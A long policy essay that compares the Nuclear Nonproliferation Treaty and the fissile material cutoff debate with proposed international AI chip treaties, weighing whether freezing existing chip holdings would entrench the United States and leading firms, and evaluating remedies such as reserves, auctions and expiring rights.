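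China called the treaty discriminatory too, although it was one of the five countries the cutoff date favoured. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records that China and France did not join until 1992. Both stayed outside for more than two decades, kept building weapons, and still joined as nuclear-weapon states. A chip treaty with a similar clause would let a country with many chips stay outside, acquire more, and still join later as a recognised holder.

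### Two replies

Defenders of the treaty argue that the definition describes a fact and does not grant a right. The wording supports them. Article IX(3) defines nuclear-weapon states only "for the purposes of this Treaty", no article permits the five to keep their weapons, and the preamble includes the elimination of all stockpiles among its goals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said Article VI requires countries to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not merely hold them.

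This reading of the text is right, but it doesn't help India much, because a temporary status is hard to tell apart from a permanent one when it has no end date and its holders can block any amendment to it.

The other reply is that a world with fewer nuclear states is safer for everyone, including countries that have no nuclear weapons. Each country gave up its option to build a bomb, but so did its neighbours. This argument is strong for a country whose main rivals would also have no nuclear weapons. It was much weaker for India, because the treaty let China keep its weapons and Pakistan, like India, did not sign.

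### Proliferation and disarmament since 1968

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In January 2025 nine countries had them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Of the eight countries listed above as able to build a bomb within ten years, only India did.

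The treaty was not the only thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had promised to defend several of those countries, and Canada pressed others to ratify after India's test. The history site Bunk describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier", because countries went on developing nuclear capabilities without building weapons. But membership grew from 46 countries in 1970 to about 190, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1960s.

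The record on disarmament is worse. The world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, and Russia and the United States still held 90% of what remained. Most of the cuts came after the Cold War, through decisions by the United States and Russia and agreements between them. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and some countries are enlarging their arsenals.

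The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, like those of 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document to a decision and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

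Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failures of these conferences on their tendency to get stuck on a single regional issue. In 2015 it was the proposed Middle East zone, which the parties had endorsed when they extended the treaty. On that view, the failures don't show that countries have rejected the treaty's basic bargain. A campaigner quoted by Geo News instead blamed the nuclear-armed states for frustrating disarmament. The drafts partly support him, because negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses remained in November.

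The treaty remains in force whatever happens at these conferences. After 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons could withhold agreement on a document, but they couldn't threaten to let the treaty expire.

### Pakistan and the fissile material cutoff

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a ban on producing more of it for weapons, usually called a fissile material cutoff treaty. Unlike the NPT, the ban would apply the same rule to every country. But a ban on new production would not limit existing stocks, so it would favour countries that have already made enough. The United States and Russia, for example, each have several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium and stopped producing material for weapons decades ago.

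The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon had the job of finding terms for starting negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In March 1995 he reported agreement on a mandate to negotiate a "non-discriminatory" ban on production. Countries still disagreed about existing stocks, so the mandate didn't mention them, but Shannon noted in his report that any delegation could raise them during the talks. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 without drafting a treaty.

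Pakistan has been able to block negotiations since 2009 because the conference works by consensus. It wants a treaty that also covers existing stocks, since a ban on production alone would preserve what it sees as India's advantage. It also objects to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters that let India import uranium for civilian reactors, because India could then use more of its own uranium for weapons. India supports a ban on future production only.

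Whether India has an advantage depends on what is counted. The table gives rounded estimates, in tonnes, published in the early 2020s by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The margins of error are wide.

| Material | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 5, mainly for submarine fuel | 5, for weapons |
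| Other separated plutonium outside IAEA safeguards | 8 | none |

The IAEA assumes that a first bomb might need 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. By that measure, Pakistan has enough weapons material for about 240 bombs and India has enough for about 90, not counting its submarine fuel. Including India's other plutonium raises its total to almost 1,100. That plutonium is less suitable for bombs, and India has set most of it aside for breeder reactors, but a skilled weapons programme could use it.

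Critics of Pakistan point out that it has kept producing plutonium and enriching uranium during the deadlock, so it may benefit from delay regardless of its views on existing stocks. Both explanations could be true. Countries were able to agree on the Shannon mandate because it did not address existing stocks, but the same dispute later became an argument over whether to start talks at all.

Countries B and C would raise the same objection to a ban on making AI chips that let countries keep the ones they had, but the objection would apply for a shorter time. The main plutonium isotope in bombs has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a lead in plutonium is more or less permanent. If no one could make new chips and each chip lasted four years, Country A's lead over B would disappear within four years. But if the treaty let each country replace its worn-out chips, the lead would last as long as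 the treaty, and B would have much the same complaint as Pakistan.

### A status or a quantity

The NPT recognises certain countries as nuclear-weapon states but does not limit how many weapons they may hold. A ban on producing fissile material, by contrast, lets any holder keep the amount it already has. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers similarly let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep roughly the number they had.

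Suppose a chip treaty set no limit for countries that held at least 1 million H100e on the cutoff date, which it would call recognised holders, and capped every other country at 100,000. A and B would be recognised. At the growth rate used earlier, A could go from 10 million to 25 million within a year, while C could only double its 50,000. If the treaty instead exempted every country's existing chips and capped each country's new chips at 6 million, C could hold up to 6.05 million.

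A status also makes the last few chips needed to reach the threshold extremely valuable. A country with 900,000 H100e could qualify by buying another 100,000, for $3 billion at $30,000 each. If it bought only 99,000, it would have to get rid of almost 90% of its stock. Under an exemption for existing chips, by contrast, each extra chip adds the same amount to what the buyer may keep. Setting the date in the past would prevent a rush to buy chips, as it did in 1968, but proving who had qualified would be harder. Everyone knew which countries had exploded a bomb, but public estimates aren't precise enough to reliably distinguish 900,000 H100e from 1 million.

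The status could also last longer than any reason for it. The five nuclear-weapon states have replaced the weapons they had in 1967 and kept their status. A country recognised for the AI chips it owned could likewise replace those chips within about six years and keep its status, and by then another country might have overtaken it.

### Belfield's NPT for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT's export rules. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for developing the most advanced AI and check whether countries follow them. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that failed the check. A country that failed could improve its rules and try again.

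This avoids the feature of the NPT that India most disliked, because a country qualifies by its present conduct, not by what it did before a certain date. It also does not cap stocks. Countries would keep their old chips, and the pressure on them would come from needing new ones. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date quickly. That may be less true in practice, because Chinese companies have placed very large orders ahead of export controls, and old chips would stay useful for longer if a separate cap slowed the supply of better ones.

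The countries that make chips would gain the most. Belfield says the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. These governments could refuse to sell to others and would be hard to cut off as a group. Belfield would also like the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies, which would give them a status closer to that of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

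Other countries would get a way to buy advanced chips, and the agency would promote research and shared benefits. Belfield accepts that critics may call this an unfair divide, as they do the NPT, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it. China would then have to meet standards written by its rivals, though he points out that it would at least have a way to get the export controls loosened.

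### Two seats on the Executive Council

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues names the United States and China as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member country would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

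The two countries would still be bound by the treaty's main rules, including the ban on larger training runs, the chip registers and the inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. Under the MIRI draft, the two Council members can amend the treaty by themselves, and the amendment takes effect as soon as they agree. Other countries may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. The NPT does roughly the reverse, exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from its central ban but making them share control over amendments, which need a majority of all parties and bind only the countries that ratify them.

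The draft compares the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and the Council has only two. The Council decides by consensus whether a country has broken the treaty, so either member could apparently block a finding against itself.

In return, other countries could buy AI chips from members with a presumption of approval, and their companies could keep the chips they own, under monitoring. They would also be safer if the treaty prevented a dangerous AI system, which Scher and colleagues consider the main point. But each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, and the Council could limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. A country without a chip industry might find it very hard to start one.

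Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stay out. The draft also permits sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against a country that tries to build superintelligence. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice, and American officials warned in the 1960s that a country could legally come close to a bomb as a member and then withdraw. The MIRI draft makes leaving harder by requiring a year's notice and making a departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

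The Council can add members, and Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries may negotiate for a seat. They do not say how many chips, or what else, would entitle a country to a seat. If India became a leading AI power in the 2030s, it would need the consent of both the United States and China to join the Council, just as it needs China's consent today to become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

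## Does favourable treatment of existing chips entrench incumbents?

A treaty that favours existing chips would keep today's leaders ahead for as long as it lasts if four things are true: a few countries and companies hold most AI chips, chip holdings largely determine who can build the leading models, a cap stops everyone else from buying enough chips to catch up, and nothing else closes the gap.

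Strong evidence shows that a few owners have most of the chips. The other premises of the entrenchment argument are only partly true, and they are much closer to true under a freeze than under a common cap.

### Who holds the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new supply rose from 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

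Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power differ partly because they count different things. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts total American computing power at 9 to 12 times China's. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that compares the computing power available to the leading laboratories in each country, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

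| What the estimate compares | US to China |
|---|---|
| Computing power supplied since 2022, by country | about 7 to 1 |
| Total computing power, April 2026 | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
| Chips owned by five US companies and by all Chinese companies, end of 2025 | about 14 to 1 |
| Computing power available to leading laboratories | about 16 to 1 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including legal purchases, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented computing. That is 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Much of it might not count in a Chinese baseline. A treaty that counted chips by owner would leave out those China rents from others, and China would have to admit to holding smuggled chips to keep them. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up roughly a third of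 China's total.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total and nearly five times what all Chinese companies own combined. According to Epoch AI, the share of the five largest American owners rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so ownership was becoming more concentrated without any treaty.

### Sixteen times the computing, seven months ahead

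Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American laboratories often delay releasing their best models. Either lag is small given the large difference in chips.

IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage in computing should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up about half of that by copying American models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds about 3.25 months. Country A's tenfold advantage over Country B would then produce a lead of about 11 months, and its 200-fold advantage over Country C a lead of about 25 months.

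These figures assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. If a treaty halved that pace, B would need about 22 months to reach the level A has today. A cap can therefore lengthen a lead, measured in months, even if nobody's share of the chips changes.

National totals also overstate what any one American developer can use, because rival firms divide the chips between them. OpenAI has 1.7 million H100e, probably the most of any leading laboratory but less than ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. The AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast that China would pool almost all of its computing while the United States pooled barely any. China has not pooled its chips, and doing so would be difficult because they are spread over many sites and several designs.

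Chip holdings matter a good deal, but if country B has a tenth of country A's chips, it can still build models that are less than a year behind A's. B would have more trouble running them, because copying a model doesn't provide any chips to run it on. It could serve only about a tenth as many users as A.

### What a cap would change

A freeze keeps the ratio between A and B at 10 to 1. A common cap of 6 million H100e with full exemption for old chips lets B build up until the ratio is about 2.3 to 1, which cuts A's lead to around four months. The exemption still favours A, but B can catch up most of the way if it can get the chips. If A controls the supply and won't sell, B gains very little from the right to hold 6 million H100e.

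Whether a freeze would entrench the United States also depends on what would happen without one. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. If that forecast is right, China's position would probably get worse without a treaty, and a freeze at today's ratio would stop the decline.

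American policy could change that. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. AI Frontiers says this could mean 2 million sales. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those sales would raise China's computing power about 70% above ChinaTalk's estimate. But Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

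AI Frontiers would rather limit sales so that the American advantage stays at around 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow exports only while the advantage is at least 10 to 1. Under either plan, the United States would try to fix the ratio without asking China or limiting its own chips.

### Renting, copying and better software

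A company can become a leading AI developer without owning many chips. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, mostly by renting. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips, mostly in Southeast Asian data centres.

The United States moved to stop this on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if its chips will give companies based in China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the US government's measure of chip capacity). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

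The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting can therefore close the gap only while the country that controls the chips allows it.

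Better software helps, but there is no obvious reason it should help latecomers more than incumbents. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A laboratory with less computing can run fewer experiments. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese laboratories have found important efficiency improvements, but points out that American laboratories can adopt them too.

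Copying has done more to narrow the gap. In a method called distillation, a developer prompts someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had reported three Chinese firms using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation also lets Chinese developers use fewer of their own chips, because American data centres generate the training data.

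American laboratories have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. ChinaTalk thinks coding will be hard to protect because a user can see the code a model writes and the tools it calls even when its reasoning is hidden.

If the White House is right, the Chinese company Moonshot used several of these routes to build Kimi K3, which it has released. The White House says Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. Moonshot considers K3 comparable to the best American models, but a US and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire, speaking at an event published by CFR. A developer that depends on copying can get close to its source,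 as Moonshot did, but can't easily overtake it.

### When old chips fall behind

Old chips fall behind new ones faster than a comparison in H100e would show. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on this index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, as the similar B200 does, GB300s can serve about 3.2 times as many requests per H100e as H200s can.

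A latecomer that filled its whole allowance with new chips would therefore get more output from it than A gets from the same capacity in old chips. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output in a test with Kimi K3. It disappears if A is allowed to replace its old chips.

### Why China might refuse second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

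Chinese commentators have objected to milder proposals than a treaty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Within days the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quotes several Chinese experts. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a cover for companies protecting their own interests. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper sound global governance of AI.

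They had some reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter chip controls and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic has separately argued for restricting Chinese laboratories' access to computing power so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. None of this was an offer of equal limits, so the reaction is only indirect evidence of how China would respond to one.

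China may also expect its position to improve if it waits. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China is catching up in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so accepting a ceiling now would waste those advantages. Epoch's forecast for Chinese chips conflicts with this view, but a government that believes it will solve its chip problem would still prefer to delay an agreement.

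ChinaTalk thinks that if American laboratories alone limited their computing or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they instead held finished models back for six months longer, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. The earlier arithmetic is consistent with ChinaTalk's view on limiting computing, since halving American laboratories' computing would lower the ratio from 16 to 8 and shorten their lead by about three months.

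The estimate of what China gains from following the United States is uncertain, as ChinaTalk partly admits, because there is little evidence on distillation. But if it is roughly right, the United States could also give up a good part of its share under a treaty and stay ahead for some time, so it would have less need to insist on a permanent freeze.

### Countries with few chips

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is the closest thing to a test of how countries with few chips would react to a cap. CSIS predicted that these countries would resent the rule, because being told "you are not allowed to try" is very different from being told that they were never going to win. It thought some of them might build modest AI industries of their own that depended less on the United States.

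A fixed cap also becomes tighter relative to total computing power as more chips are sold. The rule's allowance of 49,901 H100e per country was about 0.25% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 and would be about 0.09% a year later if the growth trend holds. According to CSIS, the rule would have hit Malaysia hardest. Malaysia's data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, partly to serve Chinese customers.

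Not every country with few chips wants many of its own. Europe is far behind in chips, yet European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed slowing AI down in September 2026, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Such countries may care more about safety, cheap access and a seat in the negotiations. The Brussels Times complains that they lack that seat, because Washington and Beijing discussed AI without them. A treaty that gave them only a small fixed allowance would prompt the same complaint as the NPT, that it creates two classes of member.

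### Would a cap protect the leading laboratories?

Most of the companies that own the chips don't build the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 31% of the total sold. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. If a treaty exempted old chips, most of the benefit would go to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which could charge higher rents once computing power became scarce.

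OpenAI and Anthropic could still gain, because a cap would hurt smaller rivals more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a start-up without a long-term contract would have to bid against it for the remaining capacity. Google would be in the best position, because it owns its chips and builds models on them.

Cheap Chinese models give American laboratories another commercial reason to want a slowdown that binds everyone. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. A million words or word fragments of input cost $0.14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is only about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to Epoch AI.

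Large companies also disagree. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a cap. Meta owns many chips, so it would gain from an exemption, but might also find it harder to catch up with the leading models. The opinion article concludes that the split is commercial as well as philosophical, though it accepts that the safety concerns are real.

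A treaty between governments wouldn't settle whether incumbents become entrenched, because each government would decide how to divide its national limit among companies. A government could give every allowance to existing owners or keep some for new firms, and it would comply either way. Negotiators who want to protect competition between companies would need to write a separate rule, such as a maximum share per owner.

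### What prior holders can claim

Owners of existing chips bought them legally and made plans that depended on them. At $30,000 per H100e, Country A's 10 million H100e cost $300 billion. If chips last four years and A's stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the average chip is about one year old, so roughly $225 billion of that investment has yet to pay off. As with old power plants, this is a reason to let A keep using the chips or to compensate it for them, but not to give it a permanent right to replace them.

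The philosopher Luc Bovens makes a different case in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke held that people who work unowned land can come to own it, provided they leave enough and as good for others. Bovens compares these people to countries that built their industries when the atmosphere still seemed able to absorb everyone's emissions. He thinks this history gives those countries some claim to a larger share of emission rights once limits become necessary, though it is one consideration among several.

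The analogy supports chip owners in one respect, since they paid for their chips, whereas nobody paid for the atmosphere. But owning chips is different from having a right to hold more of them than other countries do. The United States can also hardly say that it met Locke's condition of leaving "enough and as good" for China, because in 2022 it began blocking China from buying the best chips. Its claim is stronger against countries that could have bought chips and chose not to.

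Incumbents can also argue that a treaty needs their signature. That is a practical reason to offer them something, but it doesn't affect what is fair, and the treaty needs China's signature just as much.

### Airport slots

Airlines have operated under a similar system for decades. At crowded airports, an airline that uses a series of takeoff or landing slots at least 80% of the time may keep it for the next equivalent season. Under EU rules, unclaimed slots go into a pool, and newcomers, typically airlines with fewer than five slots a day at the airport, get priority for half of the pool.

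This helps newcomers very little at a full airport, because airlines rarely give slots back. If airlines returned 1% of slots a year, newcomers would get 0.5% a year and would need 20 years to gain a tenth of the slots. Newcomers can buy slots instead, but Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million in 2016 for one daily pair at London Heathrow, about 0.15% of the airport's annual limit of 480,000 takeoffs and landings.

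Larger transfers have had mixed results. British Airways' owner had to give up slots at Heathrow after buying the airline BMI in 2012, and Virgin Atlantic took 12 daily pairs, about 1.8% of the flights allowed there. Virgin used them to start a domestic airline, Little Red, in 2013 but closed it in 2015 because it had too few passengers. When American Airlines and US Airways merged in 2013, the US Justice Department made them give up 104 slots at Washington's Reagan National airport. Southwest and JetBlue bought most of them and were still flying there a decade later.

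The use requirement also causes waste. Lufthansa's chief executive said in December 2021 that his group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. Slots probably entrench incumbents more than exempted chips would, because a slot never wears out. An exemption that lasted only as long as each chip would free up capacity automatically, whereas a right to replace chips would work much like an airline's claim to its slots.

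### Five remedies for A, B and C

The table shows how much computing each country could use under each remedy, in millions of H100e, ten years after a freeze at 11.05 million H100e. The population rule assumes that A and C have 400 million people each and B has 1.2 billion. The last column assumes 3.25 months per doubling and the recent pace of progress, so it is only a rough guide.

| Remedy | A | B | C | A's lead over B |
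|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze with no remedy | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 11 months |
| Convergence to equal shares | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | none |
| Convergence by population | 2.21 | 6.63 | 2.21 | B leads by 5 months |
| Reserve of a tenth for B and C | 9.0 | 1.45 | 0.60 | 8.5 months |
| Auction | 8 | 2 | 1.05 | 6.5 months |
| Expiring rights | 5.89 | 2.75 | 2.42 | 3.5 months |
| Guaranteed access | 9 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 8.5 months |

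Under convergence, each country's limit moves in equal yearly steps from its present holdings to its final share. If a tenth of A's remaining chips fail each year, A could converge to an equal share over ten years without switching off any working chips. Sunk investment is therefore a poor reason for A to refuse, but A would surely refuse anyway because it would lose its whole lead. Equal shares per country also make little sense outside a three-country example, since dividing 11.05 million H100e among 190 countries would give each about 58,000. Shares based on population would avoid that problem but put B ahead, which A would like even less.

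A reserve takes a tenth of every country's limit and divides it equally between B and C. A loses 1 million H100e and about two months of its lead over B. C gets 12 times what it had, so it would probably sign, but B would still be far behind. The airport evidence suggests making the reserve available at the start, rather than filling it with whatever incumbents return.

An auction moves chips to whoever will pay most. The figures come from the earlier example, in which every party takes the price as given. A might sign if the parties divided the revenue in proportion to past holdings instead of equally, but B would have to pay A in order to catch up.

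With expiring rights, a tenth of each country's remaining old entitlement lapses every year, and the parties share the lapsed amount equally. A's limit always exceeds what is left of its old stock, so A can keep every working chip and buy a few new ones. After ten years, A would still have twice B's computing. B would have to accept having less than A for a long time, but the gap would shrink every year.

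Under guaranteed access, A must rent a tenth of its chips to B and C at an agreed price. A would find this easy to sign because it gets paid and still owns the chips. B has less reason to trust the arrangement after the American rule of November 2026, since a country that can cut off rented computing may do so in a crisis. Putting the rented chips in B and C, or in a neutral country, would make the promise more credible.

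A would most readily agree to a reserve or guaranteed access, because both leave it with about six times as much computing as B. If Goldstein and Salib are right about what China meant, a country in B's position would reject either as a permanent arrangement. Expiring rights are the most plausible option for both countries to accept. A might accept them if it wanted the treaty badly enough or expected B to catch up anyway, and it could ask for the rights to expire more slowly in exchange for a reserve that starts on the first day.
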